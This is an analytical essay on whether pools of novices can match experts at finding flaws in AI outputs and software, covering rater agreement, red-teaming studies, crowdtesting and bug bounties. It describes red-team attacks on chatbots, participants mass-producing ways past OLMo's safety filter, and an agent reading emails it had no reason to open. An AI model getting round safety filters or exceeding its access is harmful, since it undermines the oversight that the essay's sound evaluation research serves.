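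Whether a student needs expertise to notice an error can depend on what they have to check it against. With the patient leaflet for methotrexate open, a careful student can see that "one dose a day" is wrong. Without it, the student needs a pharmacist's knowledge of the drug or enough suspicion to look it up. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that gave students and medical professionals the same flawed AI answers, so the size of the gap between the two groups is still a guess.

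## Deciding what counts as a flaw when there is no specification

The patient leaflet for methotrexate works as a specification because testers can use it to determine whether "one dose a day" is wrong. Many AI outputs have no such reference. If a chatbot drafts a condolence letter, no document lists what it should contain, and two sensible readers may disagree about whether it is too cheerful.

Raters usually get a guideline, such as a rule that the chatbot must not promote hateful stereotypes. That leaves far more to their judgment than a specification like "return the number of zeros in the array".

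Without a specification, a detection rate (the number of flaws found divided by the number present) is hard to calculate. In Yucatán, every student had six defects to find, and the specification showed that each one was a mistake. Suppose a novice reports three flaws in a chatbot's travel plan. One expert lists four flaws and another lists ten, and both lists include the novice's three. The novice has found 75% or 30% of the flaws, depending on which list is used. If a third expert thinks one of the three is fine, that report becomes a false alarm.

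The studies in which people noticed about half of the errors mostly avoided this problem by planting the errors or using tasks with known answers. They therefore provide little evidence about flaws that nobody can prove.

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, so raters need a standard for the steps as well as the result. An agent might book the right flight after reading emails it had no reason to open. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, many failures show up only in the record of what the agent did, and researchers don't yet know how to define an acceptable record.

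### Three kinds of flaw

Flaws differ in what a person needs in order to show that something is wrong.

Anyone with enough time can check for some flaws, even without expertise. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists questioned an AI system about their own papers. One answer cited page 13 of a ten-page article, an error anyone could confirm by opening the article.

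Other flaws can be checked only by an expert, meaning here someone who knows the subject. The same system explained that a diffractive optic works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. A specialist pointed out that such devices work by diffraction, as their name suggests. A textbook would confirm this, but most people would have no reason to doubt the system's explanation and look it up.

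Finally, some flaws depend on whose standards apply. In a story set in Indonesia, an AI model described the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace. According to *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in AI-written text, Indonesian readers, especially Javanese ones, tend to associate a strong scent of jasmine with death and spirits. The sentence may jar them even if a French reader would see nothing wrong with it. The experts on such flaws are the people whose standards apply, so somebody has to decide who those people are before choosing reviewers.

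### Native speakers as the experts

JuICE recruited 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, mainly through universities and a crowd-work platform. They read 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice about their own countries, in English and in local languages, and marked anything culturally or linguistically wrong. Two native speakers and two AI models searched each response. A suspected error entered the final list only if every native speaker who checked it agreed it was wrong.

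Like the teenagers who tested image generators, these native speakers had relevant knowledge without professional training. But they didn't find every error they could recognise. They marked an average of 2.26 errors per response, while the final list has about 7.1 per response (7,470 errors in 1,050 responses). The AI models had proposed many more errors, and native speakers confirmed 84–93% of those proposals, depending on the model, country and language, but only 64–87% of one another's marks.

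The native speakers may have overlooked these errors and recognised them only once a model pointed them out. They may also have deferred to the models, much as the students testing the shopping assistant kept nearly all of the AI tool's labels. The models also proposed a larger share of plain mistakes in language or fact, which are easier to agree on than a wrong connotation.

Even the final list is incomplete. *JuICE* calls it conservative because it leaves out errors on which the native speakers disagreed. Anyone scored against it gets no credit for finding a real error that isn't listed, just as the professional programmers got none for complaining about missing documentation. Gaps in the list could partly explain why the best AI judge had an F1 score of only 0.51, but not why no model found more than 48% of the errors that native speakers had marked themselves.

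Forty-four people also can't represent the standards of four countries. Eight of the ten Koreans were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Older readers might have objected to different things.

### Matching raters to the rule

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to build both professional knowledge and personal experience into red-teaming at Google DeepMind. In January 2024, their red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Each conversation's instructions had up to five parts: the rule to break, how aggressively to attack, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the red-teamer's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target.

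The instructions kept people on the intended subjects. Their conversations focused on gender stereotypes, racism and medical topics, and covered most of the target groups about evenly. In two earlier exercises with more open instructions, people focused on other subjects. At DEF CON, for example, these included passwords and personal data. This evidence comes from software that grouped the conversations by topic, so it shows what people tested but not how many flaws they found.

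Two people then used a four-step scale to rate whether the chatbot had broken the rule. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. Members of the targeted group did most of the rating for hate speech and stereotypes.

Those members judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. For outsiders, Weidinger and colleagues give 30% in the text but 39% in a table. The table's figure is more believable because the outsiders' rates for hate speech and stereotypes were both 41%, so the gap is probably about six percentage points rather than fifteen. Only the difference for hate speech (50% against 41%) was statistically significant; the rates for stereotypes were 44% and 41%.

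Red-teamers who attacked their own group did not have a significantly different success rate from outsiders. So group membership seems to have affected how people judged flaws, but there is no sign that it helped them provoke any.

The 45% should not be called more accurate than the 39%. Weidinger and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the people whom hate speech targets have a more legitimate say in what counts as hate speech, but this is a choice of standard that no rating can confirm. The two groups also seemed to object to different things. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect allusions and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

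When two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both raters' reasons, then added and explained a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. They were impressed by the quality of the reasoning but didn't measure whether arbitration made the results more consistent.

Some of the raters' disputes were about the rule itself, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes breaks it, or whether the chatbot is at fault if the user tricked it. An arbitrator can settle a single case, but the next two raters will probably have the same argument unless someone rewrites the rule.

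### The judge changes the score

Red-teaming researchers often use software to determine which attacks succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found only five that developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition. Most of the rest borrowed one from earlier work or relied on the software to determine what was harmful.

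The team then ran eight automated judges from those papers on the same answers from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each model had received 520 harmful requests, disguised with the same method of attack. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. The attack success rates of the researcher and two of the automated judges were:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
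| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The two automated judges counted about 10 and 40 successes among the same 520 Llama 3 answers. Llama 3 looks safer than Llama 2 according to the HarmBench classifier and less safe according to the moderation tool. Only the difference found with the moderation tool was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researcher's labels show little difference between the models.

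The disagreement was partly about standards, such as whether an absurd fake news story about pirates is misinformation or parody, and partly due to error. For example, the moderation tool flagged 32 answers from Llama 3 that appear to have been refusals, mostly to requests about bombs or weapons.

All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher counted as successful attacks, so they agreed on most of the failed attacks but not on most of the successful ones.

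The researcher's labels are also an imperfect standard. They come from one person, who counted instructions for weapons or hacking as flaws even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. Wan and colleagues add that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

The choice of judge could easily distort a comparison between novices and experts. The students who attacked the shopping assistant judged their own success. If a strict classifier had judged specialists' attacks, any difference between the two groups' results could have come entirely from the judging.

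### Experts disagree on the hard cases

A team might hope to avoid these problems by treating an expert's answer as the truth. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides evidence on how well that works. All three researchers were doctoral students trained in political science, but they were not specialists in all of the topics. They labelled texts from 14 published studies, for example by deciding whether a text was about fiscal policy.

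For three of the studies, they could compare their labels with the original experts' labels. They found no evidence that they disagreed with the experts more often than with one another.

Five specialists with doctorates each labelled 20 texts from one of two other studies, on climate security and fiscal policy. Half were easy texts, on which 13 AI models had largely agreed, and half were hard texts, on which they had disagreed. Crowd workers labelled the same texts.

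| Who is compared | Agreement on easy texts | Agreement on hard texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| A specialist and a doctoral student | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| A specialist and a crowd worker | 68.3% | 65.8% |

Each text had only two possible labels, so two people flipping coins would agree half the time. The specialists agreed only slightly more often than that on the hard texts.

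Suppose a company tests its raters on an equal mix of easy and hard texts, using one specialist's labels as the answer key. At these rates, a doctoral student would score about 73% and might look mediocre. But a second specialist would score only about 77%, so most of the student's lost marks would not reflect a lack of expertise. The same may be true of the linguistics students who disagreed with a senior linguist about TED talks, but with only one linguist there is no way to tell.

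The crowd workers, by contrast, often disagreed with specialists even on easy texts. On hard texts, they agreed with specialists slightly more often than the specialists agreed with one another, but with only 20 hard texts, this is probably chance. Careful graduate students may therefore be able to replace specialists on work like this, but a company can't assume that any non-specialist could.

Better instructions may help more than extra expertise. In one study, three students first labelled texts with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha rose to 0.64 after they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. But they were relabelling the same texts under rules they had written themselves, so another team might gain less.

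Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting the flaw rate as a range when some outputs remain ambiguous, instead of forcing a verdict on each one. If 30 of 100 outputs are clearly flawed and another 20 could reasonably be judged either way, the flaw rate is between 30% (counting all the ambiguous outputs as sound) and 50% (counting them all as flawed).

A range suits flaws that depend on standards, such as the jasmine in the Indonesian story, better than it suits a wrong dose. If two pharmacists disagree about a dose, at least one may be mistaken, and the team should look for better evidence. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as the 12 teachers were when they all accepted the error about meiosis.

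### When specialists stand in for users

Domain experts can also be the wrong people to ask. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China and found that teams sometimes substituted domain experts' views for those of users. An engineer working on a therapy chatbot said that psychologists had advised the team but weren't familiar with how generative AI works. The engineer said the standard psychological questionnaires were fine in themselves, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them. The team eventually shortened the questionnaires.

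Red-teamers who tried to imagine the user's point of view were not clearly better. When Ren and colleagues asked them whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague and inconsistent answers.

An outside expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot produce them. Such a list is close to a specification and would allow a well-defined detection rate, but the rate would cover only harms that someone had already thought to list.

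The therapy example is one engineer's account and is weaker evidence against specialists than it seems. The psychologists may have misjudged how people would react to a long questionnaire, but users who prefer a short one can't tell whether it still detects depression. Users are good judges of whether they would put up with a product, but their willingness to use it doesn't show that its advice is correct.

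The scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues caught errors that probably wouldn't have bothered other users. One question mentioned "BVI noise", which in the paper meant blade-vortex interaction, a source of rotor noise. The AI system took BVI to mean "boundary value problem" and built a consistent explanation on that, which could have satisfied a reader from outside the field.

But the scientists were poor at catching some errors that anyone could have checked. Ten of them read answers about their own papers, and only one noticed invented citation details without prompting, because the system had got that scientist's name wrong. When the researchers gave them a checklist that covered citations, several more found such errors (five scientists according to the text, eight according to a table). The checklist always came second, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.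 A student with the same checklist and access to the papers could probably do this part of the work, which would leave the scientists more time for the physics.

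## Whether many novices add up to one expert

A team doesn't have to rely on one novice. If many people search the same system and the team keeps every flaw that anyone reports, a pool of weak testers might find as much as one strong tester. Suppose each tester has a probability p of finding a given flaw, independently of the others. One tester misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n testers miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

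$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The first-year students in Yucatán who used black-box testing each reported 4.17% of the defects on average, while the third- and fourth-year students in the earlier experiments each reported about 55%. According to the formula, 19 first-years together would report about as many defects as one of those older students, since 1 − 0.9583¹⁹ ≈ 55%.

### Flaws that no novice can find

This is too optimistic because the formula treats all flaws as equally easy to find. Suppose half of them are invisible to every novice. To average 4.17% overall, each novice must find an average of 8.33% of the visible half. Nineteen novices would then find 81% of the visible half, which is 40% of all the flaws, and no number of novices could find more than 50%.

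Even when some flaws are only somewhat harder to find than others, a pool of testers finds fewer flaws than the formula predicts from the average detection rate. Differences between the testers do not reduce the total in this way. Two testers who each find 20% of flaws would together find 36%, and a pair who find 10% and 30% would find 37%.

The Yucatán data allow a rough check of the formula. Fifteen students tested the ntree program and made two correct reports in total, so they found at most two of the six defects (33%). The formula predicts 47% for 15 students at the overall rate of 4.17%, but that rate averages two programs and is too high for ntree, the harder one. The students who tested ntree averaged 2.22%, and at that rate the formula predicts 29%, so the result doesn't show that the formula failed.

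The 16 students who tested cmdline made six correct reports between them. Gómez and colleagues don't report which defects each student found, so those reports could cover as few as one defect or as many as all six.

### Letting students test and someone else read

Each ntree student's tests exposed 17.78% of the defects on average. If the formula holds, the 15 sets of tests together exposed 1 − 0.8222¹⁵ = 95% of them. If a more experienced person then read all the outputs and noticed 70% of the exposed defects, as Basili and Selby's participants did, that person would find 66% of all the defects, or about four of the six. The students themselves reported at most two.

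The 95% figure is based on the assumptions that all six defects were equally easy to expose and that the students chose their tests independently. Without those assumptions, we know only that the pool's tests exposed at least three defects, because one student's tests exposed three. If they exposed only three, the reader would report about 35% of the six defects, barely more than the most the students can have found. If they exposed all six, the reader would report 70%.

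The 70% is also a guess for this job, since it comes from people checking the outputs of their own tests on other programs. Someone reading 15 students' outputs might get tired, but they would also see most failures more than once, because the students' tests exposed defects 16 times in total. The repetition helps if the reader misses a failure through inattention, but not if they don't know what a correct tree looks like.

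### A search needs one report, a vote needs a majority

When several raters judge the same output, teams often combine their verdicts by majority vote. A vote works very differently from a search, because a flaw that one rater notices and two overlook is lost. If each of three raters is right with probability q, the majority is right with probability

$$q^3+3q^2(1-q)$$

If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and a vote of 15 is right 95% of the time. But the readers who judged arguments from a specially trained model caught only 35% of its wrong answers. A vote of three such readers would catch 28%, and a vote of 15 would catch 11%. By Condorcet's jury theorem, adding raters makes the vote more accurate if each is right more than half the time, and less accurate below that threshold.

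Keeping every objection isn't a good solution for raters either, because the pool also collects everyone's false alarms. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions flagged 49% of the wrong ones and 26% of the right ones. If five such people judged each assertion independently, the results would depend heavily on how many objections the team required:

| Flag an assertion if | Wrong assertions flagged | Right assertions flagged |
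|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone, objects | 49% | 26% |
| Any of five objects | 97% | 78% |
| At least two of five object | 80% | 39% |
| A majority of five objects | 48% | 11% |

The majority vote removes more than half of the false alarms and loses almost no correct detections on average, but it does badly on the hard cases. Only 10% of people caught the faulty assertion about lists with repeated items, and a majority of five would catch it less than 1% of the time. If a specialist can check what the pool flags, requiring only two objections is probably a better compromise.

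These figures assume raters make mistakes independently. If the same fluent explanation fools all five raters, they are no better than one under any of the rules.

### Sixteen problems in a telephone bank

The best direct comparison between pools of novices and experts comes from usability inspection, in which people search a design for features that would confuse or slow down its users. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) gave three groups a printed dialogue between a customer and an automated telephone bank. The customer tries to move $1,000 from savings to checking, has to enter the amount in cents, and learns only at the end that the function isn't available.

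The dialogue had 16 known problems. The 31 computer science students, who had completed one programming course and had no training in interface design, each found 22% of them on average. The average was 41% for 19 usability specialists and 60% for 14 usability specialists who also had experience with telephone systems.

Everyone worked alone. Nielsen then formed many random groups on paper and counted a problem as found if anyone in the group had listed it:

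| Pool | Problems found | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 students | 51% | 71% |
| 14 students | over 75% | 97% |
| 3 usability specialists | 74% | 79% |
| 5 usability specialists | 87% | 93% |
| 2 telephone specialists | 81% | 84% |
| 3 telephone specialists | 90% | 94% |

The formula slightly overestimates the specialists but greatly overestimates the students. It predicts that six students would pass 75%, but it took 14.

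The students' results were much more uneven across problems. Over two thirds of them noticed that the error message came too late, and the same share objected to entering dollars in cents. Between 3% and 6% of the students found each of seven other problems, and none noticed that the system used "press" and "enter" for the same action. Applying the formula with each problem's own detection rate predicts that five students would find 49% of the problems, close to the actual 51%, so unequal difficulty explains nearly all of the shortfall.

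At the same rates, about three students would find as many problems as one usability specialist, and eight or nine would find as many as one telephone specialist, but not necessarily the same problems. For example, 71% of the telephone specialists but only 3% of the students objected that the menu gave each number before saying what it was for, which forces callers to remember numbers they may not need. Eight or nine students would probably miss this problem and find several that a specialist missed.

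More than half of the students noticed each of the three problems that Nielsen considered catastrophic, so a bank that wanted to fix only those would have needed very few students. The list of 16 problems is incomplete because it contains only those that somebody found. Nielsen also did not count false alarms.

### Five students for two hours, or one for ten

A team with a fixed number of testing hours can also choose between giving them to one person and splitting them among several. In *More Testers*, an experiment with 130 students, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) found that five people who each tested for two hours detected 71% more defects than one person who took 9.9 hours. All of them were students, so the experiment shows that several novices can find more defects than one novice in about the same total time, but not that five novices can find more than an expert.

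This may be partly because people tend to stick with their first idea of how a program works. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite research in which people were four times more likely to write tests that would confirm their hypothesis than ones that would contradict it. One person may spend the extra eight hours testing the same hypothesis, while a second person may start from a different one.

Splitting the same amount of time among more people doesn't always help. In data on software document reviews, which Mäntylä and Itkonen also discuss, one person reading for four hours found 18% of the defects, and two people reading for two hours each found 16%. In an experiment by Wood and colleagues, one tester found 56.5% of the defects and two found 73.0%, less than the 81% the formula predicts. Giving the two testers different techniques instead of the same one added less than three percentage points.

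### Eight reports for every defect

Companies already use large pools of non-specialists in crowdsourced testing, where people recruited online try out an app and report what goes wrong. In *Crowdtesting*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018) analysed 218 such tasks from one of China's largest platforms. The average task drew 213 reports and uncovered 26 distinct defects, or about eight reports per defect. The company paid workers roughly 3,000 yuan per task (about $500 at the paper's exchange rate), or about $19 per defect.

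New defects came in quickly at first, but later reports mostly repeated earlier ones, as one would expect if the remaining defects were hard for everybody to find. Closing a task after a long enough run of reports with nothing new would have kept a median of 91% of the defects the full crowd eventually reported, while saving 49% of the cost. The crowd may have missed other defects. In 19 of the 218 tasks, reports of new defects stopped for a while and then increased sharply again, so a strict stopping rule would sometimes have missed many defects.

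Overlap between reports can also be used to estimate how many defects exist, with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one batch of reports contains 20 distinct defects, the next contains 15, and 10 appear in both. The estimated total is

$$N=\frac{20\times 15}{10}=30$$

This would be very useful for AI systems, where nobody knows the total number of flaws. But if both batches contain mostly easy defects, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. Defects that no crowd worker can find don't affect the overlap. The study tried five versions of the method, some allowing for unequal difficulty, but the simple stopping rule worked better.

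Someone also has to recognise the repeats. *Cutting Away the Confusion From Crowdtesting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that 82% of reports on Baidu's crowdsourced testing platform were duplicates. A tester needed almost a full working day to sort 500 reports, or about a minute each. The sorting takes some care, because similar reports can describe different defects. Two workers reported, in nearly the same words, that nothing happened when they tried to share their rope-skipping record from a sports app. The screenshots showed that one was sharing a ranking and the other a detailed record, and the two failures came from different defects.

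### When everyone uses the same tool

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security weaknesses, show that members of a pool duplicate each other's work when they stop working independently. The people who submit reports range from beginners to professionals, and many now use AI tools to find weaknesses. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, complained of "enormous duplication" because people were finding the same things with the same tools. According to the project's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report the same bug on the same day.

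If ten people independently found 20% of the flaws each, the formula would give 89% for the pool. If all ten ran the same tool and got the same results, the pool would find only 20% of the flaws and report each one ten times. Real tools vary somewhat from run to run, so a real pool would probably find a share between 20% and 89%. Pools of raters may have a similar problem. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing AI-written ones, and 14 of the 44 named close similarity between different workers' answers as a sign of AI use.

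Worthless reports are a separate problem. In October 2026 Google suspended the bounty for its open-source software because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026). Apple had limited how many reports a person could have open (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying for reports and now ignores any that the sender hasn't checked by hand and documented with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

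Better reports don't necessarily mean less work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the worthless AI reports disappeared after the project ended its bug bounty. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities recovered to 15–16%, and more of the rest identified ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and some were very detailed duplicates. A month later, Stenberg reported in *The pressure* (2026) that handling them took up almost every working day.

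Published reports look much better. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) collected 9,942 publicly disclosed reports from the bounty platform HackerOne, and only 14% were invalid. But disclosed reports are a poor sample of what reviewers receive, since a company has little reason to publish an invalid one.

Reports that are plausible but wrong take the longest to sort. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026), who founded the bounty platform Bugcrowd, passes on figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue. Microsoft receives about 10,000 reports a month, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but that is still about 2,400 reports a month, enough to keep about 15 people busy full time at an hour each.

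### Two hundred reports in a weekend

The organisers of a 2024 exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference faced the same sorting problem with an AI system. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 participants searched for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A report had to show that the system systematically failed to do what the documentation for OLMo and its safety filter said it should. One bad answer wasn't enough, because the documentation already allowed for occasional failures.

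Participants filed 200 reports over two days. Judging each one was like a small peer review, according to McGregor and colleagues, so the judges used quick checks to decide which reports to read in full. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure. In several others, the judges spot-checked the participant's argument and found that it didn't match the recorded conversations.

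Partway through the first day, the judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants could mass-produce ways of getting past the safety filter, and so many claimed the smaller reward that the judges stopped paying it for these attacks by that evening. Participants were by then submitting many more reports but probably not finding many more distinct flaws.

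One prize winner, who worked at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described how much feedback a good report needed. The winner asked OLMo to summarise laws that didn't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", and the model invented their contents. The judges liked the first version of the report but wanted 20 different prompts instead of eight. The final report led the Allen Institute to add a warning about professional advice to the documentation.

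The judges' own expertise limited which flaws they could accept. They had legal experts to help with the invented laws, but they required reports in English because they had trouble assessing answers in Japanese and Korean. A multilingual group of testers is less useful if nobody can check their findings. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the judges could handle all the reports partly because the participants had similar backgrounds.

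The exercise paid out $7,400, or $37 per report filed. The judges worked through the whole weekend (CSET, 2024). If each report took a specialist half an hour to judge at $120 an hour, judging cost $60 per report, more than the average reward.

### What sorting does to the price

Nielsen's figures make it possible to compare the cost of two pools that found about the same share of problems, 14 students and three usability specialists. Suppose a student costs $20 and a specialist $200, so the students cost $280 in total and the specialists $600. At their average detection rates, the students would file 49 correct reports and the specialists 20, each pool covering about 12 distinct problems. If someone who earns $120 an hour sorts the reports, the total cost is:

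| Sorting time per report | 14 students | 3 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| None | $280 | $600 |
| 1 minute | $378 | $640 |
| 10 minutes | $1,260 | $1,000 |
| 1 hour | $6,160 | $3,000 |

The students cost less than the experts at Baidu's sorting speed but twice as much at Microsoft's. The two groups cost the same when sorting takes about five and a half minutes per report. These figures use invented wages, and with a larger pay gap the students would remain cheaper at slower sorting speeds.

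Treating every report alike also overstates the students' cost, because many of their reports are duplicates. Suppose the sorter spends a minute on each report to group the duplicates, then an hour on each of the 12 distinct problems. The students would then cost $1,818 and the specialists $2,080. But if each of the 14 students also files two plausible false alarms, all different, grouping won't remove them, and those 28 reports would add more than $3,400 to the students' cost.

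## What pay, grades, training and AI assistance change

The price comparison between 14 students and three specialists used fixed detection rates. A company can raise or lower those rates through how it pays people, what it teaches them and which tools it gives them.

### What each kind of pay rewards

A flat fee per item rewards speed unless someone checks the raters' work. If a company pays raters 50 cents for each chatbot answer they check, a rater who spends five minutes on each answer earns $6 an hour, while one who skims each in a minute earns $30. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that, without monitoring, human nature will lead raters to give random answers to save effort. That seems plausible, though it is hard to say how many raters do it.

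Paying raters for agreeing with each other discourages random answers, but it also discourages them from reporting a flaw that most others miss. The readers who judged the specially trained model's arguments accepted 65% of its wrong answers. A reader who caught one of those errors would have agreed with a randomly chosen colleague only 35% of the time, so under this pay scheme they would have earned more by accepting the wrong answer.

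A bonus for each flaw rewards volume, as the $50 rewards in the OLMo exercise did. Bug bounties usually pay more for severe flaws, which gives people a reason to look for them but also to exaggerate severity. Curl provides the closest thing to a before-and-after test, since the worthless AI reports disappeared after its bounty ended. But AI tools were improving at the same time, which may also explain the change. Many people kept sending reports without a bounty, so money can't have been everyone's motive.

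A salary doesn't depend on the number of items reviewed or flaws found, so an employee can spend a whole day on one suspicious output, but is also paid for a day spent finding nothing. Basili and Selby attributed their professionals' effort to a desire for the study to improve testing at their own workplace, rather than to pay.

A course grade rewards whatever the teacher marks. Basili and Selby's students had two reasons to learn the techniques properly, because their grade depended on the experimental work and they needed the techniques for a major class project. In Edwards's data structures course, where the grade depended on branch coverage, students covered nearly every branch but missed most of the bugs.

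These cases differ in much more than pay, so they can't show how many more flaws a team would find by changing the incentive. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Their incentives ranged from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety, but the review did not compare the results of different incentives.

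### Why students may try harder than a crowd

Students in an experiment usually have a teacher nearby and often have a grade at stake. Even without a grade, taking part in person may affect how they behave. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a pilot in which 88 student volunteers answered a survey in person. They did not see some habits common online, such as browsing other websites partway through.

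Student experiments can therefore overstate what an online crowd would find, even if the two groups are equally skilled. Suppose supervised students notice half of the failures. If a third of the crowd click through without reading and the rest do as well as the students, the crowd's average falls to about 33% (0.5 × 2/3).

Crowd workers have a reputation to protect, because many employers accept only people with a good record. For their main survey, Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98%. On one of the two platforms they used, most of the workers who met that standard still appeared to use AI to answer.

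### Crowd workers who pass the task to AI

The main survey ran in July and August 2025 and asked 250 people about drones and privacy. Software recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin suspected people of using AI if they admitted it, if they copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or if they pasted something for every open question. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting, they had to judge from the answers and other data.

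| Platform and version | People | Suspected AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, ten-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, five-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but the fall from 8% to zero after a polite request could easily be chance, because it is a difference of only four people.

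Disabling copying and pasting did not make people pay attention. 29.4% of that group gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Nobody knows for certain who used AI. Everyone on Prolific denied using it, including the five people whose behaviour looked suspicious.

Speed is a poor clue to whether someone used AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers took unusually fast completion as a sign of them. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes and the others took six, a difference that was not statistically significant.

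All of this concerns written survey answers rather than ratings. AI use may be harder to detect in ratings, because a rater can copy a chatbot's answer into another chatbot and then click "correct" without pasting anything back. The problem probably extends beyond surveys, since 58 of the 100 researchers with experience of written crowd studies had used such studies to evaluate model outputs.

A company might not notice from its accuracy figures that its "human" ratings came from AI, because the two can be similarly accurate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 crowd workers judge 3,957 items, ranging from factual claims to whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI model Sonnet. On the items Sonnet got wrong, the raters were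 right 36.7% of the time.

If all the raters had secretly copied Sonnet's answers, their accuracy would have risen slightly, to 65.3%, and the company might have thought their work had improved. But they would have corrected none of Sonnet's errors, and catching those errors is a large part of the reason for paying human raters.

### What training adds

Practice alone seems to help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked crowd workers to research whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% of the time in a later wave from the same pool. The researchers did not assign practice at random, and weaker workers may have dropped out between waves, so practice may explain only part of the gain.

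The evidence that a full course in testing helps is weaker than it looks. In *Experience Report*, Lemos, Ferrari and colleagues had 20 final-year computing students write two short functions before a 72-hour testing course and two more towards the end of it. On average, the earlier functions passed 70% of the researchers' tests and the later ones passed 84%.

Eight students who took a software design course instead of the testing course also improved, from 59% to 70%. They gained 11 percentage points, compared with 14 for the testing students, so the testing course may have added only about three. Lemos and colleagues had removed four students with extreme results from the testing group. With those students included, the testing group's improvement was not significant at the study's 1% threshold.

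The testing students may mainly have learned to take more care. They spent about 50% longer on the second pair of functions than on the first, while the design students spent less time. The study measured how well students wrote their own code, which is a different skill from finding defects in someone else's.

Raters usually train with a calibration round. Everyone labels the same sample separately, the group discusses its disagreements, and someone updates the guidelines before the real work begins. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of AI models, advises teams always to do this and calls skipping it the most common cause of low agreement, but gives no figure for the benefit. The three political science students who rewrote their own labelling rules agreed much more afterwards, which suggests the benefit can be large.

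Raters can agree more without catching more errors, as the 12 teachers' shared mistake about meiosis shows. A team that calibrates its raters should therefore include some items with known flaws, to check whether the discussion makes raters more accurate or only makes them agree more.

### Examples and definitions in the instructions

Rewriting the instructions is cheaper than running a course. In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues reported testing five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to write 100 attacks and tried them on five AI models, and another AI model judged the replies.

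Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower with explicit definitions of harm (15.1%) than without them (18.7%).

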